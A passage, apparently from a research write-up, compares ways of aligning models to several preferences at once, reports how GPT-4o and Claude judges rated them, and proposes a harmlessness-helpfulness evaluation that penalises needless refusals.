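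Luo and colleagues did use independent judges in another experiment, where each of 945 requests came with four preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately rated each response from 1 to 5 on every preference. One measure was the share of responses that scored at least 3 on all four, so a mixture of answers that each met only some of the preferences would not raise it.

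The two judges ranked the methods in nearly the same order but differed greatly in strictness. With Qwen3-8B, 75% of MATO's responses met all four preferences according to GPT-4o, and 51% according to Claude. A model given the preferences only in its prompt got 70% and 47%. Independent judges therefore seem more reliable for comparing methods than for measuring quality, although Luo and colleagues didn't check the judges' ratings against people's. They also left out the trained methods, because training a model for each of the many preferences would be impractical.

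That obstacle does not arise with only two objectives. Judges could rate the harmlessness and helpfulness of responses separately, without knowing whether RiC, scalarised RLHF or a weight-conditioned RL policy produced them. Testing each method at eleven settings on 200 prompts would require 6,600 responses and 13,200 ratings. This is feasible if language models do the rating and people rate a sample as a check. Half of the prompts should be harmless, so that needless refusals count against a method.
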